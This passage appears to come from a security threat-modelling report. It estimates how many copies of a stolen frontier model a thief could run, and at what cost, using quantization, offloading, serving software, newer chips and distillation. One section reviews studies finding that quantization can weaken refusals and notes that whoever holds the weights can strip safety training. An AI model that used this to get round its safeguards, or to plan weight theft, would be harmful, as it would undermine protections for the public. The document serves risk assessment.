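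Lee and colleagues quantized the model's weights, KV cache and intermediate results to 4 bits. *Mix-Quant* (2026) found that doing this can substantially harm agents working with long texts. After further training designed for the purpose, however, Lee and colleagues' 4-bit model scored 65.9% on AIME, against 65.5% for a 16-bit model with the same amount of training, and produced 3.1 times as many tokens per second on B200 chips. Training also helped at 3 bits in *Right On Q* (2026), which trained small models on text written by their quantized versions and came within four points of full precision across nine tests. At 2 bits, ordinary rounding after training did poorly.

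A thief who can do some training can therefore probably go below 4 bits with smaller losses than simple rounding would cause. Even so, halving the memory would be a modest gain compared with the choice of speed, which changed the number of copies by a factor of 35.

### Dangerous abilities and safety training

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, measured an ability with more direct bearing on harm. Their agents received a description of a known software flaw and had to produce an input that crashed the flawed program but not the repaired one. Each version of a model made 30 attempts, three on each of ten tasks:

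| Model | Solved at 16 bits | Solved at 8 bits | Solved at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters (mixture of experts) | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | 21 | 21 | not tested |

No quantized version solved more than one fewer than its original. With 30 attempts per version, the study could have missed a moderate loss, and six of the ten tasks were easy enough for most versions to solve. Still, the results give no reason to expect that 4-bit weights would make a stolen model much less dangerous in this respect. The study did not go below 4 bits or cover other dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. For those, the closest evidence is Kim's results on ordinary programming, which are only loosely related.

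The quantized agents did not use noticeably more tokens either. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) warns that low-bit models can write more on the same problem, which would cancel part of the saving. In the software-flaw tests, however, the typical ratio of tokens used before and after quantization stayed between 0.93 and 1.14.

Several studies have tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after quantization, and the results vary a lot with the method. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. With one family of formats, the largest change in the refusal rate was under 3 percentage points at 8 and 4 bits, 8 points at 3 bits and 16 points at 2 bits. With two other common 4-bit methods, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points in seven of eleven cases, while the general quality of the answers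 held steady.

Quantization doesn't change safety behaviour in the same direction in every model. Kaya (2026) found in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B had a compliance rate 10 percentage points lower on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. A 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B became more willing to continue a harmful answer started by someone else, and a third model showed no clear change. None of the three shifted at 8 bits. Quantizing the cache can have a separate effect. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that the refusal rate of Google's Gemma 2 9B was 73% both at full precision and with a 4-bit cache, but 13% with a 2-bit cache.

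These results matter more to legitimate users of quantized models than to a victim of theft. As Kaya points out, anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. A threat model should therefore not rely on refusals at any precision.

### Keeping weights in ordinary memory

A server also has ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips and often larger. The servers that Quilici and colleagues tested had 3 TB of it, almost twice the size of Kimi K3, set aside for caches. A thief could keep the weights there and send each part to a chip when needed. With this technique, called offloading, the obstacle is speed rather than memory capacity.

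Kimi K3 uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers for each token. Based on its published dimensions, those experts contain about 49 billion parameters, or 26 GB at 4.25 bits each. Even if one large chip held everything else, the experts' weights would have to reach it from ordinary memory over a standard link, which carries around 64 GB a second. A single copy could then generate at most about 2.5 tokens a second. The server's own processors could instead do the experts' arithmetic without moving the weights to the chip. They can typically read memory at 500 GB a second, which would raise the limit to about 19 tokens a second.

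Running many copies would not help much. A hundred copies, which together use about five-sixths of the experts, would need 1.2 TB at every step. Over the link, each step would take about 19 seconds, so the hundred copies together would write about five tokens a second. With the server's processors, they might reach 40 tokens a second. These are calculated upper limits, and a real system would be slower.

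Reading the weights from disk would be slower still. NVIDIA's B300 server took about 18 minutes to start up with its 1.6 TB version of Kimi K3, which implies a read speed of roughly 1.5 GB a second. At that rate, one token would take 17 seconds. Faster drives would help, but probably not enough for agents that write thousands of tokens per task.

Quilici and colleagues measured the offloading of caches, which works better because each copy needs only its own cache. With 196 coding sessions on eight B200s, the chips' own memory already held 73% of the input, and ordinary memory held nearly 20%. On H200s, which have less room for caches, delays became unreasonable as the number of sessions grew.

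Offloading could let a thief with little hardware run one slow copy of a very large model. That might be enough to ask the model questions, but it would not support a large population of agents.

### Consumer hardware

Graphics cards for home computers have 8 to 32 GB of memory. Kim's 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B takes 10.1 GB, down from 55.6 GB for the original, so it fits on many of these cards. On a 96 GB workstation card, it generated 89 tokens a second with a short context and 71 with a context of 64,000 tokens.

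Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general tests. The finding compares different models. Developers keep training better small models, and a new one can match last year's large one on these tests with a small fraction of the parameters. The large model stays the same size, so the finding doesn't show that a stolen frontier model could soon run on a home computer.

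Fitting Kimi K3 into 32 GB would require storing it at 0.09 bits per weight, or about one bit for every eleven weights, which rounding cannot achieve. At 4 bits per weight, the model would need about 50 cards with 32 GB each, not counting caches. Home computers also lack the fast connections between chips that large models rely on.

A small gap on general tests also doesn't mean that the small model can do the same work as the large one. In Unsloth's tests, the unquantized Qwen3.8-27B solved about 40% of the DeepSWE tasks. Kimi K3 solved 67% with the same agent software.

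## How much do serving software and newer chips change the number of copies?

Once the weights fit in memory, a thief needs serving software, which takes in the copies' requests and schedules the chips' work on them. Good serving software, such as vLLM and SGLang, is free. Most of its methods either produce more tokens each time the chips read memory or avoid repeating work.

### Why the first copy costs as much as a full server

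A server of eight B300 chips rents for about $25,000 a month whether it runs one copy or several hundred, so each extra copy adds almost nothing to the bill until the server is full. A thief who runs a single copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on it pays $25,000 a month for that copy. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 coding sessions on such a server, which brings the monthly rent down to about $65 per session.

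According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, decoding with a small batch does one or two operations per byte read, on chips built to do two to three hundred. A second copy therefore mostly uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

Two measurements of Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's newest 72-chip rack, allow a rough estimate of the difference. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that with 5 requests at once, each received 160.9 tokens a second. With 1,536 requests, each received 31.9. If a step takes a fixed time a plus a time b for each copy, as in the earlier formula, then

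a + 5b = 1 ÷ 160.9 seconds ≈ 6.2 milliseconds

a + 1,536b = 1 ÷ 31.9 seconds ≈ 31.3 milliseconds

which gives a ≈ 6.1 milliseconds and b ≈ 0.016. The first copy therefore takes up as much of the system's time as about 370 later ones. Two points make a weak fit, and the two runs may have used different settings. Still, total output rose from 804 to 48,929 tokens a second, so if both runs used the same hardware, each token cost about one sixty-first as much. The price was speed. Each request ran at a fifth of its former rate, and the slowest tenth waited more than nine seconds for an answer to begin, up from a fifth of a second.

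A thief can't save much by running only a few copies of a large model. Someone who needs only one copy could use the hardware's spare capacity to make many attempts at the same task for little extra money.

### How serving software fits more copies on the same chips

Keeping an agent's KV cache between steps avoids a lot of prefill. The median request in the sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

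A fault in ATOM, the serving software of the chipmaker AMD, illustrates how much processing a cache can save. In a test with 48 simultaneous sessions, only 5.6% of the input came from the cache, because ATOM found most of the matches but discarded them when a small piece of recent state was missing. After engineers fixed the fault, the share rose to 96.45%, which cut the input that the chips had to process by a factor of about 27.

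Old caches can also move to ordinary memory or disk when the chips' memory fills up. ATOM reloads a 32,000-token cache from ordinary memory in about 0.32 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to recompute it. Nexithon Technologies describes a larger test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which eight B300s served 512 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Keeping caches on shared fast disks gave 3.7 times as many output tokens as using the chips' memory alone. But WEKA sells storage, and a load of 512 sessions suits its product. Quilici and colleagues found that the caches only just overflowed the chips' memory at 384 sessions, so the disks would probably have helped much less at that load.

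Speculative decoding speeds up token generation. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Each pass reads the weights only once, so a copy that gets three tokens per pass runs almost three times as fast, with no loss of quality. The method helps most when few copies are running, because in a full batch the arithmetic units are already fully used and every wrong guess wastes some of their time. The draft model also has to match the outputs of a particular large model. A thief who did not take the developer's draft model would have to train one, though this takes far less work than training the large model.

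Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share chips, because processing a long prompt delays every copy that is generating text. Operators of large systems therefore often run each phase on separate machines and send the finished cache from the prefill machines to the decode machines. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that this separation produced more tokens per chip at almost every speed tested with DeepSeek R1. On AMD's MI355X chip, it helped only when each copy ran slowly, probably because the software was immature.

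A thief with one server can get part of the benefit through better scheduling. In a test on DeepSeek V4 Pro, forcing some decode steps between prefills raised output by 141%. The median wait for an answer to begin also rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds, which would annoy a customer but might not matter to someone running agents overnight.

Batching works less well for mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K3 uses 16 of a layer's 896 experts for each token, so an average of one copy in 56 uses a given expert at a time. With 100 copies running, the chips read an expert's weights to process only about two tokens. About 2,800 copies would have to run at once for 50 to share each read, and their caches would not fit on one server if the texts were long.

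If an operator spreads a model's experts over 72 chips instead of 8, each chip holds about 12 experts per layer instead of 112. This frees memory for caches and lets the chips process a much larger batch together. The chips must exchange data at every layer, so the method depends on very fast connections. At 60 tokens a second per user, Patel and colleagues measured nearly three times as many tokens per chip on a 72-chip GB200 rack as on an eight-chip B200 server. At 130 tokens a second, where batches are small enough for one server, the rack had almost no advantage. A thief without racks is therefore at the greatest disadvantage when running many slow copies. The rack's advantage also depends on software. Eight-chip servers beat the racks on output per dollar when running the Chinese model MiniMax M3, for which nobody had tuned the code that spreads experts widely.

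### AgentX and the gain from newer chips

NVIDIA's H100 and H200 belong to its Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300 and their rack versions, the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's gain over Hopper in running agents is much larger than its gain in arithmetic speed. In AA-AgentPerf, Artificial Analysis found a "step change" in the number of agents a system can run, and Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports a 20-fold gain for the GB300.

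SemiAnalysis published its AgentX benchmark in August 2026. Its staff had recorded their own work with coding agents, collecting more than 8,000 sessions and 3.4 million requests. The benchmark uses 393 of these sessions, all from Anthropic's Claude Code. For privacy, it replaces the text with artificial text of about the same length, but preserves which parts repeat from one request to the next. It also reproduces the pauses while tools run (median 3.84 seconds) and the helper agents that appear in 44% of the sessions. SemiAnalysis replayed the sessions at different loads on more than 1,000 chips of at least nine types, running each measurement for an hour.

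*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026, Epoch AI) introduces the Inference Performance Index, which models how much agent work each chip can do based on its arithmetic speed, memory and connections to other chips. The table compares SemiAnalysis' and Li's results with NVIDIA's own AgentX figures.

| Newer and older chip | Work | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 over H100 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 12 times the performance per dollar | Quilici and colleagues |
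| GB300 over H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 10 times cheaper per token | NVIDIA |
| GB300 over H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 15 times the tokens per megawatt | NVIDIA |
| GB300 over H200 | Kimi K3 | about 80 times the tokens per megawatt | NVIDIA |
| GB300 over H100 | modeled agent work | about 25 times the capacity per chip | Li |

For a thief who rents chips, the gain per dollar matters most, and it is the smallest, at around tenfold. Gains per chip look larger partly because they leave out the higher price of newer chips.

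The higher figures are partly due to a lack of software work for the older chips. Quilici and colleagues explain that Hopper chips would need code written specifically for a 32-chip arrangement to run Kimi K3 well, and that NVIDIA and vLLM's maintainers had not been working on this. An owner of many H200s who wrote that code could presumably close some of the eightyfold gap.

The gain also depends heavily on how many copies the thief wants. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 was competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar when few sessions were running, but it fell behind at high loads, where it ran out of memory for caches. Older chips are therefore a reasonable choice for running a few copies of a model that fits on them, but using them to run thousands would be very expensive.

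Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, but this can misstate how many agents the chips can run. A GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100, yet by Li's estimate it can do the agent work of 25. Two thieves with equal computing power could therefore differ tenfold in the number of agents they can run. Some of this difference comes from how the chips are wired together. In the index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, though both have the same generation of silicon.

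The change is slower across the world's stock of chips because old chips stay in use. By Li's figures, agent capacity grows 4.6-fold and computing power 2.6-fold over a year, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents by the end of the year.

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, may bring another large step. NVIDIA measured up to 30 times the GB300's tokens per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) also reports a 35-fold lower cost per token. But NVIDIA compared the chips at 160 tokens a second per user, and Blackwell chips produce far fewer tokens in total at such speeds, as the example of the thief's 64 B300s showed. The gain for copies running at 30 tokens a second is therefore probably much smaller. Amazon's chips may also offer savings. *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (EconoTimes,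 2026) reports that Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar on a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters.

### How much of this a thief would get

If the stolen model has a familiar design, the thief gets most of the software gains for free. SemiAnalysis mainly used published recipes for vLLM and SGLang. Engineers have proposed more than 70 improvements to public software, using AgentX as the benchmark. On MiniMax M3, vLLM's output was close to that of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving software.

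Public software can still be improved. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that Maxwell, the company's AI system for optimizing code, reached three times vLLM's peak output on the same B200 chips with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The company is reporting on its own product and tested only one model, so the gain may not carry over to other models.

Serving software can run a model with an unfamiliar design poorly at first, as happened with Kimi K3. On the day of release, vLLM could run the model on AMD's MI355X only for short, single requests. AMD's code failed in long agent sessions, and vLLM was unusable for realistic work on that chip for the first week. On B200s, the model has to run across several servers, and vLLM could not combine speculative decoding with one of the main ways of dividing a model between them. Performance was very poor until developers fixed this, not long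 before SemiAnalysis published its results on August 24. Hopper chips still had problems at that point. Long runs that used LMCache, a public caching program, to keep caches in ordinary memory produced corrupt text and eventually crashed the chips.

Progress was quick where a company assigned engineers to the problem. By late August, AMD's ATOM software on the MI355X beat even a GB300 rack running vLLM on performance per dollar at some response times. This was less than two months after the model's release, but the weights were public and many people were working on the same code. A thief would have to do this work in secret with a small team, or accept slow copies.

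Software tuning can keep raising a model's output for months after it first runs well. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that NVIDIA raised its output on DeepSeek R1 by a factor of 2.7 in six months on the same hardware. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, NVIDIA reached five times its launch-day output at 100 tokens a second per user, partly by running larger batches. But Patel and colleagues saw no change in DeepSeek R1's output on the H200 over four months, because the software was already close to the chip's limit. A thief running a familiar model on an older chip therefore has little to gain from further tuning.

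### Careless and expert operators

Skipping batching would reduce the number of copies more than any other mistake. A simple script that answers one request at a time would run one copy per server, or 8 copies on the thief's 64 B300s instead of 3,000. Few thieves would do this, since public serving software batches automatically.

Among people who use such software, the gap is smaller. Some measured improvements give a sense of it:

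| Improvement | Output compared with before | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping caches on disk when the chips' memory is full | 3.7 times | Nexithon Technologies |
| Forcing decode steps between prefills | 2.4 times | Quilici and colleagues |
| Compiling code once instead of for each length of text | 1.27 times | Quilici and colleagues |
| Six months of software updates | 2.7 times | The Decoder |

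Multiplied together, these improvements come to about thirtyfold. That is too high for a typical case, because the improvements overlap and were measured on different models and loads, and anyone who installs a current version of the serving software gets several of them automatically. For a familiar design, a reasonable guess is that a careless operator runs a tenth to a third as many copies as an expert, or 300 to 1,000 on the 64 chips. For a new design, the gap could reach thirtyfold in the first weeks, and a careless operator might not get the model running at all.

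These estimates are guesses and could easily be off by a factor of three. None of the measurements compared operators of different skill using the same model and chips, as a proper test would. They mostly come from engineers reporting changes that worked, often compared with software that had a known fault. An expert might also exceed 3,000 copies by improving the public software on which that figure is based. AI systems like Maxwell may narrow the gap between skilled and careless operators, since a careless operator could leave the tuning to one of them or to the stolen model itself.

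The operator's skill affects the quality of the copies' work as well as their number. In one test of SGLang with separate machines for prefill and decode, the model had to find facts in a text of 127,500 tokens. It found 2 out of 128 because the software put parts of the cache in the wrong place. After a fix, it found all 128. The faulty version ran at normal speed, so an operator who looked only at tokens per second would have missed the fault.

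## How fast does a stolen model get cheaper to run?

Threat models usually extend a year or more into the future, and recent estimates put the fall in AI prices at a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year. But those estimates track the cheapest model at a given level of ability, which is usually a newer model than the one the thief has. The cost of running the stolen model probably falls by a factor of only 1.5 to 3 a year, with an extra drop early on if public software is not yet optimized for its design.

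### The price of reaching a given score

In March 2025, Epoch AI took scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the cheapest model that matched each score over time. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's much smaller Phi 4 scored 53% for 12 cents per million. The trend line through the cheapest models that matched GPT-4's score over that period falls 40-fold a year.

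Across all the benchmarks and scores, the rates of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The top figure appears to come from just four models over seven months of 2024. The trend line for matching GPT-4o on the science questions fell about 53-fold in that time, which is equivalent to 900-fold over a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

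Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. A model with cheap tokens that writes very long answers therefore gets no undeserved credit. They then fitted this equation:

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

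Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. Because the equation has a separate term for the score, β₂ measures how the price changes over time among models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

The main results exclude any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate is based on 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that the price rose.

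Gundlach and colleagues also ran the regression on open-weight models alone. Any company can serve these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. A falling price is therefore more likely to reflect better technology than a smaller profit margin. Open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. The cost of a given amount of chip performance fell about 30% a year, or 1.43-fold. Dividing by this leaves a fall of a little over 3-fold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithmic progress.

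A thief can't count on getting that factor of 3. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly, to include better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and small models trained on the output of large ones. These advances all produce new models and don't make the stolen one cheaper to run.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the fastest of the recent estimates, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's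 GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

### Why the estimates differ

One reason is that the studies measure price in different units. Epoch AI's 2025 study used the price per token, while the later studies used the price of a whole answer. Newer models, especially reasoning models, often write many more tokens per question, so the price of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token.

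The measured fall in cost also depends on how recently a model first reached a given score. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of matching a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else sells. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across score levels. On GPQA Diamond, cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A study that concentrates on recent, high scores will therefore report a faster fall.

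The choice of models matters too. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value of their time, the fall on the science questions slowed from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. For open-weight models, it was only 1.2-fold.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline across the market. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability built from 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability fell only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. Some of the gap with Roodman again comes from the unit, because the price per token doesn't count savings from shorter answers. Zhu also tried to measure the price per task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models that set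 Roodman's lowest costs, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

Zhu also found that six of the ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Without those six, the annual fall shrank to about 30%. A new small model trained on the questions looks more capable than it is, which makes ability seem to get cheaper faster than it does. The other estimates also rely on public benchmarks, so the same problem could inflate them.

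| Source | Period | What the price buys | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | three years to early 2025 | a million tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | a benchmark run at a given score | 5 to 12 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | same | same | about 4.6 times |
| Roodman | since 2023 | the cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 times |
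| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | a million tokens at a given ability, averaged over the market | 1.7 times |
| Zhu, same models throughout | same | a million tokens from the same model | 1.07 times |

The figures from Gundlach and colleagues and from Roodman seem the most useful for estimating when many people will be able to afford a given ability, since someone who only wants the ability will pick the cheapest model that has it. The last row of the table is closer to a thief's situation.

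### The newest models cost more to run

The best available model gets more expensive to use even as older abilities get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models are larger and reason for longer. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement in the score takes 100 times as much inference, the cost of the best result rises tenfold.

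On the science questions, scores improved about half as fast at a constant cost per run as they did when spending could rise. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming, perhaps because those skills gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of use.

A thief who steals a new frontier model every year would therefore face rising running costs, while one who keeps an old model would pay less each year but fall behind the frontier. A forecast that combines next year's best abilities with a 13-fold fall in cost mixes up these two trends and makes the thief look far stronger than either trend justifies. How long a new ability's extra cost lasts is disputed.

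### When prices move and costs don't

All these studies measure prices, because developers rarely publish their costs. A price includes a profit margin, or sometimes a loss, so it can change even when the same chips produce the same number of tokens.

*The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. Customers had moved to cheaper models and developers had cut prices. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% after its launch, probably more because of competition than because its chips or software had suddenly become five times more efficient. Roodman and Bye's example also uses Luna, so depending on which price they used, OpenAI's cut could account for a factor of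 up to five in the 725-fold drop.

Anthropic charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI throughout the year. Ramp's chief economist took this as a sign of pricing power, though the two companies' customers also use different mixes of models. On the AIME problems, the price of a given score fell about 2.5 times as fast for all models as for open-weight ones. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the faster fall in closed models' prices to shrinking margins.

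A thief avoids the developer's margin on tokens but, if renting chips, still pays the cloud company's margin. For the 64 B300s, an owner's cost is 47% below the retail rent, a gap as large as one quarter's fall on Roodman's trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. A shortage can raise the rent for the same chip, so a renter's cost per token might stay flat for months even as the software improves. A state that already owns its chips would be largely protected from this, at least until it needed more.

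Some prices may also understate what a thief would pay per token, because developers may be subsidizing their customers, as Zhu acknowledges.

### How fast the same weights get cheaper

Better chips, better serving software and quantization can all lower the cost of running fixed weights, but only better chips are likely to keep lowering it year after year.

Epoch AI estimates that the arithmetic performance a dollar buys in new AI chips rose about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Agent work per dollar rises faster, because newer chips also have more memory and faster connections. The B300 does 12 times as much agent work per dollar as the H100 and reached customers about three years later, which works out to a 2.3-fold gain a year. Li's figures suggest a similar rate. Over a year, each unit of the world's computing power became able to run 1.8 times as many agents. If a dollar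 also bought 1.5 times as much computing power, the combined gain was 2.7-fold. This is only a rough check, because the 1.8 figure covers all chips in use and the 1.5 figure covers only new purchases.

These rates apply to busy systems. A thief who runs only a few copies gains much less, because older chips remain competitive at low loads. Owners of old chips gain nothing from new ones until they upgrade.

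Improvements to serving software lower the cost most in a model's first months and stop helping once the software runs close to the chip's limit, as the tests of DeepSeek R1 showed. Quantization lowers the cost only once, and the saving is modest if the developer already serves the model at 4 bits.

Another estimate comes from tracking the same model's price over time. Zhu's same-model index, which includes open and closed models, fell only 7% a year, almost certainly more slowly than costs did. Developers tend to launch a better model at a similar price and leave the old model's price alone, even if they can now run it more cheaply. Some prices even rise, and Gundlach and colleagues noticed that this usually happened when cheap providers stopped offering an old model.

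The price of running Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, fell faster in its first year. Epoch AI's price table lists the 13-billion-parameter size at 56 cents per million tokens in July 2023, 35 cents in December and 22 cents the following April. The first price is for the chat version, which costs the same to run. At that pace, the price would fall 3.5-fold in a year. The price of the 7-billion-parameter size fell from 20 to 13 cents in four and a half months, or about 3.2-fold a year. But these are short records of small models, from a time when serving software was improving quickly and providers were competing for a new market. Some of the fall probably came from providers cutting their profit margins.

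For a thief who runs many copies and keeps moving to newer chips, a fair central guess seems to be that running costs fall about 2.5-fold a year. That is between the 1.5-fold gain from chip arithmetic and the roughly threefold fall in Llama 2's price. The table applies several rates to the earlier example, in which $199,000 a month pays for 3,000 slow copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Assumed annual fall in cost | Monthly cost per copy after two years | Copies for $199,000 a month |
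|---|---|---|
| none | $66 | 3,000 |
| 1.07 times (posted prices of the same models) | $58 | 3,400 |
| 1.5 times (chip arithmetic only) | $29 | 6,800 |
| 2.5 times (central guess) | $11 | 19,000 |
| 13 times (newer models of equal ability) | $0.39 | 510,000 |

Applying the 13-fold trend to the stolen model would overestimate the number of copies by a factor of 27 after two years. The thief could reach the numbers in the last row only by replacing the stolen model with newer ones that anyone can use.

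Stolen weights have little value left once a public model can do the same work for less, which may happen fairly soon. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by a few months to a year. If a theft gives an advantage for only about a year, the thief's costs fall by perhaps 2.5-fold in that time, so the cost at the time of the theft matters more than the trend. The advantage could last longer if the stolen model was well ahead of anything its developer had released, or had a dangerous ability that general benchmarks don't measure.

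### When a thief could gain from distillation

A thief can also use the stolen model to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. In this process, called distillation, the large model generates many worked examples and the smaller model is trained to imitate them. Epoch AI describes distillation as one of the main ways new abilities become cheap. It lets the thief benefit from the faster trend, but the thief has to run a training project, and the smaller model is somewhat less capable.

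The computing cost is modest if the thief starts from a small model that is already public. Suppose the training set has 100 billion tokens, which is a generous guess. With 3,000 copies running, the 64 B300s generate about 90,000 tokens a second, so producing the training set would take 13 days and cost $84,000 in rent. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, or 1.6 × 10²² operations for a student with 27 billion parameters. A B300's peak speed at 16 bits is about 2,250 trillion operations a second. If training reaches 40% of that speed, the same chips would finish it in a little over three days, for another $21,000.

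The total of about $105,000 is roughly half a month's rent for the 64 chips. It could easily be several times too low, because learning from agent sessions also means processing everything the agents read, and first attempts at training often fail. The thief would also need people who know how to distill a model, and the chips couldn't do the work the thief stole the model for while they were being used for distillation.

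Running costs may fall by less than the difference in size suggests. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, while the student uses all 27 billion, so the student needs a little over half as much arithmetic. If that halved the rent, the project would pay for itself in about a month. A mixture-of-experts student with fewer active parameters could save more.

The student's main advantage is that it can run on much smaller hardware. At 4 bits it takes up about 14 GB, compared with 865 GB for the original, so it fits on many home graphics cards. A thief could rent large servers for a few weeks and then do without them. After a public leak, one capable group could produce a version that thousands of people could run.

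The student would also be worse at difficult work, judging by how far Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary model of this size, trails Kimi K3 on DeepSWE. Distillation might close part of that gap, most likely on tasks like those in the training examples. It therefore suits a thief who wants a lot of one narrow kind of work over several months and can check the results. The original weights are better for a short operation, or for one that depends on a few copies doing the hardest tasks.

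A less drastic option is to train the stolen model itself to write less. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. If a thief could halve the tokens written per task without losing accuracy, each copy would finish writing in half the time but would still need the same large servers.

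## Which harms need many copies, and which need only a few?

As inference costs fall each year, a thief can afford to run more copies, but some harms, such as advising a person who is planning an attack, need only one good copy. Other harms depend on scale. A search for software flaws usually finds more as the number of attempts grows, and replacing a company's staff would take thousands of copies working for months. Inference cost is therefore a serious obstacle only to harms that need many copies.

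### One copy as an adviser

Suppose someone planning a biological attack lacks expert knowledge and asks a stolen model for help. If q is the chance that the advice turns a failed attack into a successful one, and H is the harm a successful attack would do, then

expected added harm = q × H with one or more copies, and 0 with none

Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people and its probability, q, is 1% (an invented figure). The expected toll is 100 deaths whether the thief runs one copy or 3,000, because the planner has no time to read what the other copies write. A person reading 250 words a minute reads about 6 tokens a second, a fifth of what a single slow copy writes.

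The computing is also cheap. A server with eight B300s can hold a model of Kimi K3's size and rents for $34 an hour, so a hundred hours of questions would cost $3,400. Even a copy running from ordinary memory, at up to 19 tokens a second, could write faster than a person reads, but if it reasoned for 20,000 tokens first, the answer would take about 18 minutes to begin.

Extra copies might slightly raise q, a planner's chance of success, by checking each other's answers, but q also depends on the planner's laboratory, materials and practical skill. A public leak matters more because it lets more people try. If m people each try, and each success causes harm H, the expected harm is m × q × H, which is proportional to the number of planners, not the number of copies each one runs.

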